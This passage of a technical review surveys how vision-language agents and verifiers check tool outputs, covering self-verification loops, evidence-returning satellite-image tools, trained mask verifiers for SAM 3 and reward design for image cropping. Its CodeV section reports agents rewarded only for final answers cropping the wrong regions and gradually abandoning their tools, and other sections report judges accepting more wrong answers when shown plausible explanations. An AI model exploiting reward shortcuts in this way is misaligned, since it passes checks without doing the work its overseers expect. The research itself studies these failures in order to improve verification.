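An agent can use a verdict to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues tested this with a five-round loop. In each round, a fresh verifier judged the current answer, and the model received the verdict and explanation before answering again. They ran the loop on 200 questions for each combination of model and dataset, once with plain verification and once with MirageCheck.

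With plain verification, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%. Among questions the model first answered wrongly, the plain verifier approved a wrong answer at least once for 87.7%, compared with 42.7% for MirageCheck. After five rounds of plain verification, the model had the right answer to only 1.5% to 5.9% of the questions it first got wrong, depending on the dataset.

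The loop's prompt may have contributed to the loss of accuracy, because it includes the instruction to "provide a corrected answer" even if the verdict was "correct". This could lead the model to change a good answer. Almost a third of the average difference comes from one combination, Qwen3-VL-8B on the VQA-RAD dataset, which finished at 34.0% with plain verification and 59.5% with MirageCheck. Of the 30 combinations, 21 ended higher with MirageCheck, 7 ended lower and 2 were equal.

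MirageCheck prevented a loss but produced almost no gain, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. The clearest example is Phi-4-Multimodal on the PathVQA dataset. The share of its initially wrong answers that were falsely approved fell from 86.3% to 0.8%, yet its final accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 35.0% under plain verification. Verifier gain measures the quality of the answers that pass, and it leads to better final answers only if the model sometimes gets the question right on another attempt.

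### Checking the label on an object

*Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tests VLMs on naming things in everyday scenes, which is closer to the work of an object detector. Each model was given a photograph with one region specified and asked what the region contained. The same model then received a crop of the region, or the photograph with the region marked, and answered yes or no to whether the proposed label was right.

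The researchers compared this check with telling the model to review and refine its answer, and counted a changed answer as a rejection. The yes-or-no check raised the F1 score from 51 to 62 for LLaVA-1.5, from 48 to 60 for ViP-LLaVA and from 22 to 41 for CogVLM. Cropping worked best for LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, while marking worked best for ViP-LLaVA, whose training included marked images. The two methods differ in both the question and the picture, so the comparison does not show how much the crop contributed.

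They then repeated the checking and answering. The table gives accuracy on 100 crowded scenes from the ADE20k dataset. The open-source models had five rounds of yes-or-no checks and GPT-4V had three. "Review and refine" always had three rounds. Perfect verdicts came from the dataset's labels and showed only whether the model's last answer was right.

| Model | First answer | After "review and refine" | After yes-or-no checks | After perfect verdicts |
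|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |

Asking for a review made every model worse, while the yes-or-no check made every model slightly better. The check may have worked better here than plain verification did in the medical loop because everyday objects are easier to recognise than medical findings, and because a crop shows little besides the object. Some of the remaining errors are probably differences in word choice, since the dataset has separate labels for "grass", "field" and "hill".

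Even when every verdict was correct, close to half of the regions, or more, still had a wrong label. The published version, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors by Themselves?* (2025), reports that GPT-4o, like GPT-4V, made limited use of perfect feedback. A model told that "toilet" is wrong must still choose among "bathtub", "sink" and many other labels. After a rejection, an agent therefore has reason to try a different tool or a closer view instead of having the same model try again.

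### Larger and newer models

VeriMap's results may overstate the problem because its models are small. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including several from Google and OpenAI, on 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to mislead VLMs. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers the models judged, and 96 were wrong. The table shows the six proprietary models' results when they saw an answer without an explanation, and their accuracy when they answered the questions themselves.

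| Verifier | Own accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 38.5% | 9.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 59.4% | 6.1% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.6% | 58.9% | 13.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 82.3% | 7.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.2% | 71.9% | 22.6% | 53% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the models in VeriMap, but it still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. Each false acceptance rate is based on only 96 wrong answers, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. GPT-5.4 mini, which was judging its own answers, had the highest false acceptance rate of all 14 models. This fits the own-error effect, although one model's result could have other causes.

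The models accepted wrong answers less often when the questions were easier. Cai and colleagues also paired 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The 14 models answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own and accepted 16% of the wrong answers, compared with 57.6% on the harder set. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but the contrast supports the idea that checking an answer about a picture takes much the same ability as finding it.

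The verifiers were more lenient when each answer came with a short, plausible justification. On the harder set, average false acceptance rose by 12.7 points and false rejection fell by 10.7, while the models' ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more of the wrong answers when they came with an explanation. For most verifiers, seeing an agent's reasoning alongside its answer can make them accept more wrong answers. Having the model answer the question itself before judging helped on average, but the benefit varied between models.

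Evidence is mixed on whether large models favour their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, compares three models checking their own and each other's solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's, which suggests that Gemini's errors were hard for any verifier to find. All three models were best at finding the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

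### When a tool made the error

A detector's mistakes may be easier for a model to catch than its own, as suggested in the first section. Lu and colleagues' results on text support this. Their verifiers brought the largest gains when they checked answers from another model family and the smallest when they checked their own. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. An object detector works quite differently from a language model, so its errors may overlap less with the verifier's, but these experiments did not include one.

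A separate, capable judge can help with images too. In *When to Rethink* (2026), models from the InternVL3 family judged the answers of two small Qwen models, which answered again after a rejection. This improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, and stronger judges helped more.

A VLM checking output it did not produce is still limited by what it can see. Both the detector and the verifier may fail on a small, dark or half-hidden object. On a set of visual illusions and anomalies in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2% and people scored 93.3%. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) tested visual checking directly. On three tasks about whether an image contained what a description called for, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 0.2 below people on a scale from 0 to 1.

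The 71.0% from VeriMap is probably too pessimistic for a household robot. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, five VLMs had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images than on medical ones. The researchers did not match the questions for difficulty, so the gap may reflect harder questions as well as unfamiliar images.

The type of tool error should also matter. If a detector labels a tomato as an apple, it still returns a box, so the verifier can crop the image to that box and look for a feature that distinguishes tomatoes from apples. If the detector misses the tomato, there is no box to crop to, and the verifier has to search the whole scene, as the detector did. MirageCheck's approach seems better suited to a wrong label than to a missed object, but Jin and colleagues tested it only on answers to questions.

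A box can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a further test by Cai and colleagues, 12 models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers about everyday scenes when they saw the answer alone, and 57.5% when it came with an explanation. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the models rejected 50.3%. The boxes marked the named objects correctly, but those objects were the wrong answers to the questions. Knowing where an object is may not help a verifier judge whether it is the right answer.

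Jin and colleagues tested how much relevant information helps models judge simple claims. Five of their models judged claims about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48.3% of attempts without help, 44.3% when the prompt included the region's position along the wrong axis, and 57.3% when it included the position along the relevant axis. The relevant number helped, but these small models still failed often, even though they only had to compare it with the midpoint.

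## Making tools return evidence with their results

A verifier must redo much of a tool's work if the tool returns only a label or a number. If the tool also returns the outline it drew or the pixels it counted, the verifier can compare these with the image. RSure-Agent, the satellite-image system from the first section, uses this idea to check each result before the agent reads it.

The timing matters because a warning may not undo the effect of a false result the agent has already read. In the *ToolGate* experiment by Liu and colleagues, a sceptical prompt only partly restored a model's belief in an object it could see.

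### Silent errors in satellite-image tasks

Before building RSure-Agent, Liu and colleagues measured how often tools misled existing agents in 1,229 runs from three benchmarks. EarthBench requires calculations on photographs, spectral data and maps of quantities such as surface temperature. ThinkGeo has multi-step questions about what satellite and aerial images show, and TerraLogic requires long chains of spatial analysis.

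| | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 248 | 436 | 545 |
| Model running the agent | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Tasks that relied on a tool's result | 88.7% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| Of these, tasks with a silent error | 22.7% | 41.3% | 39.8% |
| Of these, tasks where the error reached the answer | 82.0% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

The researchers checked the tools' results against experts' reference solutions. An error "reached the answer" if the agent used it and then gave a wrong answer consistent with it. The percentages imply about 370 such tasks, or 30% of the total.

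These errors arose naturally, unlike the planted errors in most of the earlier experiments, so there is no clean run to compare them with. The agent may also struggle with the same images that the tool gets wrong. The ThinkGeo agent's published accuracy is only 9.8%, so it would probably have failed many of these tasks even with correct tool results. The last row of the table therefore shows how often a wrong result led to a matching wrong answer, but not how many more tasks the agent would have completed with correct results.

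### What the tools have to return

RSure-Agent verifies the results of three tools. One finds objects and describes what is visible, one measures counts, areas and distances, and one runs calculations on grids of pixel values. (A fourth tool looks up reference notes, which the system does not verify.) Each of the three returns

R_t = (σ_t, o_t, E_t)

where σ_t is a status code such as "ok" or "insufficient", o_t is the output, and E_t is the process evidence. The evidence has three parts:

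- Source. This records where the output came from, including the detection model and its thresholds, the sensor, the image resolution and any formula used.
- Intermediate results. These include the outlines of objects, their confidence scores, the pixels counted, and the numerator and denominator of a ratio.
- Validity. This shows which pixels were usable, whether the tool covered every class of object requested, and which steps of a calculation failed.

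An output that lacks a required field fails the check even if its status is "ok". When the data are too poor for an estimate, the tool must return "insufficient" and a reason. These rules expose some silent errors before a model has to judge the output.

In one task, the agent has to measure the area of the small vehicles in an image. The tools run without errors and return 506.6 square metres. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many vehicles there are, but the verifier also receives the mask, the set of pixels that the tool counted as vehicle. The mask covers a swimming pool, so the verifier can reject the output without estimating the area itself, and it does. The agent then refines the mask with a segmentation model, SAM 2.1, and the new area is 34.2 square metres, within the accepted range of 29.4 to 35.9.

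### Checks that need no model

Before the verifier sees an output, a program applies three tests, all of which must succeed:

V_det = (σ_t = ok) ∧ Valid(a_t, E_t) ∧ Novel(a_t, h_{t−1})

Here a_t is the tool call, h_{t−1} is the history before it, and ∧ means "and". "Valid" covers the required fields, coordinates and statistics. For example, a calculation about a region fails if the region is empty. "Novel" rules out a call that repeats an earlier one. If a test fails, the agent receives the diagnosis but not the output.

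In a task about temperature trends in the Ganges Delta, the agent asked a calculation tool for two output fields that did not exist. The program reported the error, and the agent corrected its call and reached the right answer. Such rules add almost no overhead, but they do not test whether an output matches the image, so the mask with the swimming pool passed them all.

### A tool's track record

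The verifier also receives a score for how well the tool has done on similar tasks:

r̂(z, v) = (n_valid(z, v) + 1) / (n(z, v) + 2)

where z is the type of task, such as counting objects, v is the tool and its settings, and n is the number of past calls. n_valid counts the calls that ran normally, returned a well-formed result and belonged to a task the agent answered correctly. The added 1 and 2 pull scores from small samples towards one half, so eight successes in eight calls give 0.90 instead of 1. The system ignores scores based on fewer than eight calls. If it has no score for the exact settings, it uses one for a broader group, and if that is missing too, the verifier judges without a score.

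Liu and colleagues built the scores by running GPT-4o on 1,200 separate tasks, which produced 10,795 tool calls. One way of counting objects scored 0.975 on counting tasks, while the tool mode for comparing images from different dates scored 0.321 on detecting changes. They instructed the verifier to require stricter evidence when the score is low and told it that a high score "never waives evidence".

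These scores are limited because they come from the outcomes of whole tasks, with no labels on individual calls. A correct detector call counts as a failure if the agent then makes a reasoning mistake, and an incorrect call counts as a success if the agent recovers. The score therefore depends partly on how hard the task was and how well GPT-4o handled it. Comparisons within one type of task are probably more informative. In change detection, a general description of the images scored 0.947, so task difficulty alone does not explain the 0.321. Even there, the agent may have used the two modes on different kinds of question. Labelling a sample of calls by hand would show how closely the scores follow each tool's real accuracy, but the researchers do not report such a test.

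### Accept, reject or ask for more

Outputs that pass the program's tests go to the verifier, which works in a separate context without the agent's reasoning. It receives the task and its type, the image, the tool call, the output, the evidence and the track record. *FaithEyes* (2026) describes a similar division, in which one VLM solves the problem and, in a second role, judges each processed image without seeing the first role's reasoning or code. But its verdict goes back to the agent as part of the tool's result, so the agent still sees images that were judged bad.

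RSure-Agent's verifier accepts an output if the evidence supports it and rejects it if the evidence shows that it is wrong or does not apply. Otherwise, it requests more evidence and specifies what is missing. After a request, the agent can make up to three further calls, which count towards the task's limit of ten and go through the same checks. When the agent has finished, the model writes the final answer in a fresh context, using the accepted outputs and any reference notes.

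A verifier that can only accept or reject has to guess when the evidence is inconclusive. A third verdict, "inconclusive", is useful if another tool call can resolve the question. In one task, the agent had to determine which way a vehicle was facing. The detector returned a box of 67 by 71 pixels, which was too close to square to indicate the direction. A second call located the windscreen at the upper left and the rear at the lower right, and the verifier accepted that result. VeriCUA, a verifier for computer tasks by Sun and colleagues, can also decline to decide, but it runs only after the agent has stopped and can no longer act on a request for more evidence.

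A verifier can also be right to accept an output that is inadequate for the task. In one example, the task was to find the average surface temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the data contained no images from September. The tool correctly averaged the seven available images at 314.02 kelvin, and the verifier accepted the result with a note of the dates covered. The agent then tried another method, but the data it needed were also missing. The benchmark required an answer, so the agent chose the option closest to the tool's average, which was 314.56 kelvin, but the correct option was 312.02 kelvin.

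### How much the checks helped

Liu and colleagues turned on the two parts of the check one at a time, with GPT-5 as both agent and verifier. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.9% | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Verification without track record | 66.9% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| Verification with track record | 68.1% | 23.6% | 31.4% |

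A separate ThinkGeo score for answers grounded in the image rose further, from 24.8% to 32.6%. Across the three benchmarks, the full system gave roughly 46 more correct answers out of 1,229 than the version without checks. The gains are more convincing together than any one would be alone, because they all go in the same direction.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the process evidence, because the researchers did not test the same verifier without it. In another test, on 420 multiple-choice questions, RSure-Agent was on average 5.7 points more accurate than the same 11 models answering directly. But the models had no tools when answering directly, so the gain cannot be attributed to verification in particular.

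The checks also reduced the share of tool errors that reached the answer, measured as in the survey:

| | No checks | RSure-Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 95.5% | 69.6% | −25.9 points |
| ThinkGeo | 93.4% | 71.2% | −22.2 points |
| TerraLogic | 96.8% | 75.5% | −21.3 points |

The starting rates differ from the survey's because they come from RSure-Agent's own tools with the checks turned off. Each column also covers a different set of tasks, since a rejected output changes what the agent does next.

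Errors still reached the answer in about seven out of ten tasks with a tool error. Only accepted outputs enter the agent's history, so in those tasks the verifier had presumably accepted at least one wrong output. Liu and colleagues do not report how many individual outputs the verifier wrongly accepted or rejected, which would be the most direct measure of its reliability.

The verifier rejected only 52 calls outright. At least one output failed verification in 569 tasks, and the verifier requested more evidence in 545 of these. In 520 of the 545, it accepted an output after a request, and the agent answered 246 of those 520 tasks correctly (47.3%).

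This last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same tasks would have ended correctly if the verifier had not made a request. On EarthBench, 59.4% of the tasks in which the verifier accepted an output after a request ended correctly. Accuracy on the remaining EarthBench tasks works out at about 89%, so the verifier probably made requests on harder tasks. On TerraLogic, the corresponding figures are 34.0% and about 30%.

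### Three ways of checking on EarthBench

The researchers also compared RSure-Agent with two earlier methods, which they adapted to the same agent and tools. One was the checklist from the household-robot experiment. The other came from *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), an early system for checking a model's own answers with outside help.

In *CRITIC*, a model answers a question, then spends a few rounds checking the answer with a tool such as a search engine, writing a critique and revising the answer. On three sets of factual questions, the method raised ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures the overlap in words with the correct answer, by 7.7 points. When the model had to supply the evidence from memory, the gain was only 2.3 points. The tool mattered less for school-level mathematics problems, where ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with a program's results and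 to 77.0% without them.

*CRITIC* thus uses tools to check the model, the reverse of RSure-Agent. Gou and colleagues put the search results directly in the critique, so their method depends on the tool being right. On satellite images, the tools that check an answer can make the same silent errors as the tools that produced it.

| Method on EarthBench | Correct answers | Model calls per task | Tokens per task | Mean time per task |
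|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.9% | 7.1 | 90,454 | 460 s |
| Checklist | 65.3% | 9.9 | 125,322 | 557 s |
| CRITIC | 66.9% | 8.9 | 148,562 | 610 s |
| RSure-Agent | 68.1% | 8.4 | 107,860 | 477 s |

RSure-Agent was the most accurate of the three methods and used the fewest tokens, though still 19% more than the agent without checks. The difference in token use is clearer than the difference in accuracy. EarthBench has 248 tasks, so the four percentages correspond to 161, 162, 166 and 169 correct answers, and each has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

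Liu and colleagues do not report a task-by-task comparison, which could be more precise. In such a comparison, RSure-Agent's lead of eight tasks over the agent without checks would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if RSure-Agent got wrong no more than two tasks that the other agent got right. Its lead of three tasks over CRITIC could not be significant, regardless of which tasks each agent got right.

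Verification without the track record scored 66.9%, the same as CRITIC and four tasks more than the checklist. The comparison with the checklist is the study's closest measure of what process evidence adds, but a difference of four tasks is too small to be conclusive. The checklist version also differed in other ways, such as having only two verdicts.

### Error rates for single outputs

A medical system with a similar design provides stronger evidence on individual verdicts. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, had each tool put its result on a "card" with the material behind it. In a test for glaucoma, three segmentation models outlined the optic disc and its central hollow, the cup, in 400 photographs of the eye. Each card showed the outlines drawn on the photograph and the resulting ratio of cup height to disc height, which tends to be larger in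 glaucoma. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, decided which cards to accept, then made the diagnosis in a separate context using only those cards.

The researchers counted a card as wrong if its ratio was off by more than 0.10. Each cell below gives the figure for eyes with glaucoma, then for eyes without it.

| Verifier receives | Correct cards accepted | Wrong cards accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph and cards | 87% / 76% | 19% / 22% |
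| Cards only | 83% / 74% | 27% / 31% |

With the photograph, balanced accuracy works out at 84% for eyes with glaucoma and 77% for eyes without. Qwen3-VL-8B was also one of the six models in Jin and colleagues' audit of self-verification, all of which accepted at least 46% of their own wrong answers about medical images. The same model can evidently judge an outline drawn on a picture much better. These results don't show that the outline alone made the difference, because the verifier here had not produced the outlines, judged one narrow kind of result and could compare three cards. Zhang and colleagues did not test cards without outlines.

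They did include a control that RSure-Agent's evaluation lacks. Because a filter may help simply by giving the model less to read, they also tested a random filter that accepted as many cards for each case as the real filter did. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two image tasks and accuracy for the text questions.

| Cards given to the model | Glaucoma | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Medical text questions |
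|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Random selection | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Verifier's selection | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

The verifier's choices beat the random ones on all three tasks, but they were much better than accepting everything only on the glaucoma task. The tools there were wrong so often that using all their results was no better than using none. On the other two tasks most cards were useful, so verification could help less and each false rejection did more harm.

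### Comparing the results of different tools

An agent can also look for errors by checking the same thing with different tools. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) does this for cloud systems whose settings may no longer match their specification. One agent runs commands and another interprets the results. The second can reach a conclusion about a setting only after K different tools have checked it. For instance, it might receive a server's logs from both a logging tool and the files on the machine.

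The researchers broke one of two monitoring tools by making it return an empty result without an error message. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed with gpt-oss-120b as the model.

| | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
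| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues summarise the result as a recovery from 27.3% to 50.0% when a tool is faulty. But the faults had barely affected the single agent, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, so most of the gain seems to have little to do with catching errors. The researchers attribute much of the gain to dividing the work between two agents, but with K = 1 the work was divided the same way and there was no gain. Requiring a second source evidently helped, perhaps by preventing hasty conclusions. An empty result is also easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

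With K = 3, the system failed every task because the benchmark rarely offered three different ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. A rule that requires several sources should also give agents a way to continue when there are too few.

As with a verifier and an agent, a second tool helps only to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) reports that medical tools often fail on different cases, so someone who always knew which tool to believe could do much better with several of them than with the best one alone. But a disagreement between two tools shows only that at least one is wrong, not which one. Their track records could help to decide. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent that learns from rewards which tool to believe for each type of question.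 Comparing tools can't reveal an error they share, so Zhang and colleagues' verifier uses conflicts only to decide where to look and bases its verdict on the image.

### Turning agreement into a score

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance Agent Harness*, turn agreement into a numerical test. Their agent has to mark the part of an object that a person or robot would use for a task, such as the handle of a drawer. It combines three scores from 0 to 1:

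- Consistency (ω) is the overlap between the detector's box and the segmentation model's mask, as a share of the area they cover together.
- Stability (ζ) is high if the marked region stays in the same place when the agent zooms in.
- Sufficiency, written s here, is higher when more of the evidence supports the region. A mask counts for more than a web search.

The total is

score = 0.5ω + 0.3ζ + 0.2s

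The agent accepts the region if the total is at least 0.8 and ω is at least 0.5. The second condition is redundant, because a total of 0.8 already requires ω to be at least 0.6. If the agent doesn't accept the region, the lowest score relative to its target determines the next step. Low consistency leads to a new segmentation, low stability to a closer view, and low sufficiency to a different tool.

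When Huang and colleagues removed this check, the average overlap with the correct region fell from 60.5% to 52.3% on one benchmark and from 52.7% to 50.9% on another. They chose the weights and thresholds from tests on the same two benchmarks, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The total does seem to follow accuracy. On the first benchmark, the average overlap was 74% for the 500 of 600 tasks that needed only one detection, 52% for those that needed two, and 34% for those that needed three. The check therefore identified the hard tasks, but further attempts did not make their results as accurate as those for the easy ones.

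The scores are less objective than the formula makes them look, because the language model is prompted to work them out. In one published example, the agent has to show where to hold a bucket to lift it. The stability score rose from 0.42 on the first attempt to 0.72 on the second, which was enough for acceptance, although the agent had not zoomed in on either attempt. Consistency is also not an independent check, since the segmentation model starts from a point that the detector supplies. If the detector picks the wrong object, the segmentation model may outline that object neatly, and the two results will match.

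## Training models to verify

Most of the verifiers described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. These models often disagree about the same output. In *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of visual explanations, three prompted models compared candidate masks for each object and chose one or rejected them all. Across 35,748 decisions, they agreed so rarely that the researchers kept a mask only if at least two of the three models had chosen it.

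The alternative is to train a verifier on examples of good and bad outputs. Those examples need labels, and the verifier learns whatever the labels record. For Meta's SAM 3, the labels came from people who judged millions of masks by eye. In *FaithEyes*, one model both crops images and judges the crops, and the labels come from the order of an earlier agent's tool calls.

### Human verdicts on masks

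SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". To produce its training data, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, had one model propose phrases and another propose masks. Each result then went through two checks:

- Mask verification: does this mask fit the phrase, and is it well drawn? A mask with holes fails, and so does a neat outline of the wrong object.
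- Exhaustivity verification: do the accepted masks cover every instance of the phrase in the image? If not, a person adds the missing ones.

At first, people did both checks, and this phase produced 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model, on these human verdicts so that it could do the checks itself. The masks came from real models, so the verifier learned from errors that models actually make.

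For mask verification, the model is given two views of the image: a wider view with a box around the object, and a close-up with the mask highlighted. Using two views keeps small objects visible and makes the model less likely to mistake the highlight's colour for the object's. The model then chooses one of five lettered answers. A program reads the probability the model gives to each letter, so every verdict comes with a score. For exhaustivity verification, the model is given an image with boxes around all the accepted masks and chooses from six answers.

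Training had two stages. The first used over 200 million image-text pairs from both tasks. Many came from the correction work, since a mask drawn by a person is an example of a good mask, and an image a person has finished is an example of full coverage. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned a separate verifier for each task, using about 10 million high-quality human verdicts in total.

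To compare the verifiers with people, the researchers used cases that several annotators had judged. They took one annotator's verdict as the human baseline and treated the majority vote of the others as correct.

| | One person | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mask verification | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Exhaustivity verification | 81.8% | 81.1% |

One person agreed with the majority on only three in four masks, so many of these cases probably have no clear answer. The verifier's small lead on masks may also come more from consistency than from better vision, because a model trained on millions of verdicts learns the typical verdict, which is also what a majority vote measures. The researchers do not report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

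### Why missing objects are harder to judge

Exhaustivity is harder to verify than masks in new domains, meaning unfamiliar kinds of images or phrases. The mask verifier usually matches people in these domains without further training, while the exhaustivity verifier usually does worse than people until it has trained on a few thousand examples from the new domain. The accuracy figures alone do not show that exhaustivity is the harder task, because people agreed more often on it than on masks.

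A likely reason is that when the detector misses an object, there is no mask to show the verifier where to look. This is also why a missed tomato is harder to catch than a mislabelled one. If the verifier can't recognise kefir, it can't identify a glass of it that the detector missed.

The researchers measured the time saved on images of food and drink, a domain that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had been trained on. The table gives the average time a person spent on each image-phrase pair.

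| | People do both checks | Trained verifiers do both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 207 s | 152 s |
| Object absent | 30 s | 6 s |
| Average for the dataset's mix | 50 s | 23 s |

The verifiers therefore roughly doubled the speed of annotation. About three quarters of the saving came from phrases for absent objects, which make up 88.5% of the dataset. When the object is present, people still have to draw any missing masks.

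The same verifiers can also check the finished SAM 3's outputs, which is closer to what an agent needs. Carion and colleagues use a score from 0 to 100 that combines recognising whether the object is present with outlining it correctly. SAM 3 alone scored 54.0, and people scored 72.8. SAM 3's score rose to 61.2 when the exhaustivity verifier judged whether the object was present, and to 62.3 when the mask verifier also removed bad masks. The improvement was smallest in crowded scenes, where searching the image is hardest, with the score rising from 60.3 to 62.7.

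Most of the gain thus came from deciding whether there was anything to find, and little from inspecting the masks. The result is still encouraging, because the verifiers improved SAM 3's output even though they had filtered its training data. Its errors might well have been ones they tend to miss.

The filtering also made the training data better. SAM 3 improved only a little when trained on unchecked masks of food and drink, but much more when the verifiers had removed the bad masks. With enough data, the filtered masks worked about as well as human-checked ones, as long as the training also included high-quality data from other domains.

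### Errors made on purpose

Few research groups can collect millions of human verdicts. A cheaper method is to damage correct outputs, so that the label is known in advance. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with masks of objects in videos in *Audit After Segmentation*. They left some masks intact, cut holes in some, and expanded or shrank the edges of others. They also added a second object to some masks or replaced the right object with a wrong one, such as the woman playing a violin instead of the violin.

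Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 16,761 of these masks. Given the video, the sound, a description of the object and a mask, it estimates how much the mask overlaps with the correct one. It also names the type of error and recommends accepting the mask, revising it slightly or heavily, or rejecting it. It did better than general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but the test masks came from the same procedure as the training masks, so it had already been trained on this kind of artificial damage. They also report that the model can detect failures in existing segmentation systems, which is a more relevant test.

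A fixed set of artificial errors can also become too easy as the verifier improves. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) addresses this with a training loop that creates mismatches between images and descriptions, judges them, repairs them and judges them again. The mismatches change as the verifier learns.

*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) compares a trained verifier with a prompted one. In the system it studies, a detector proposes 300 boxes and a small network picks the one that fits a description, such as "the person not wearing a helmet". The trained verifier is a second small network, of a kind introduced in *HKVLM* (2026), which uses the internal state of a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decide whether the system should answer at all. Ma, Yan and Wu trained it on correct descriptions and on descriptions swapped in from other images. The prompted verifier is the same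 VLM, asked a yes-or-no question.

| Test | Trained verifier | VLM's yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some descriptions swapped between images: correct outcomes | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| An attribute in the description altered: descriptions rejected | 33–38% | 87–91% |
| RefBench-PRO, a public benchmark: correct outcomes | 48% | 52% |

The trained verifier outperformed the VLM on the kind of error it had been trained on, although tuning the threshold for the VLM's "yes" narrowed the lead to 1.1 points. The verifier did worse than the VLM on every public benchmark that tests descriptions with no matching object.

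The labels probably explain much of this. They recorded only whether the described object was in the image, so an example counted as positive even if the system had picked the wrong box. The verifier therefore learned to judge whether the object was present, not whether the box was right, and it did just as well without any information about the box. A swapped description often names something that is not in the image, but when an attribute is altered, the image can still contain a very similar object. A verifier for an agent's detector would need labels that record whether the box is correct.

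### An outside judge for image crops

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts to train the agent whose outputs it judges. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and each attempt receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

If the reward depends mainly on the final answer, an agent can learn to call tools without relying on what they return. In *CodeV*, presented at CVPR 2026, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined agents that zoom in on parts of a photograph. They had GPT-4o inspect the crops behind each correct answer on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large images. At least one crop showed an object from the question in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. For the other correct answers, the agents had cropped the wrong part of the image.

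The researchers' own agent, CodeV, earns a reward for its crops as well as its answer:

R = λ_acc r_acc + λ_tool r_tool

where r_acc is the score for the answer, r_tool is the average score of the tool calls, and the two λs are weights. The answer has the larger weight. In one example, the question is what colour the slippers are, and the agent cuts a region of 200 by 100 pixels out of a photograph of 2,251 by 1,500. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then judges the crop. It sees the question and the crop but not the agent's reasoning or code. A crop that clearly shows an object from the question scores 1, a partial match 0.5 and a miss 0.25. Clear misuse of the tool, such as impossible coordinates, earns a negative score.

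When the agent was rewarded only for its answers, it gradually stopped using its tools. Its accuracy averaged 67.5% on perception benchmarks and 51.2% on reasoning benchmarks. Adding the judge raised these figures to 69.7% and 54.2%. With the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge, they were 68.7% and 52.4%, so roughly half of the improvement depended on using the larger judge.

The crops improved more than the answers did. About 80% of CodeV's correct answers on V* came with a relevant crop, but the share was still only about 19% on HRBench-8K, which has much larger images.

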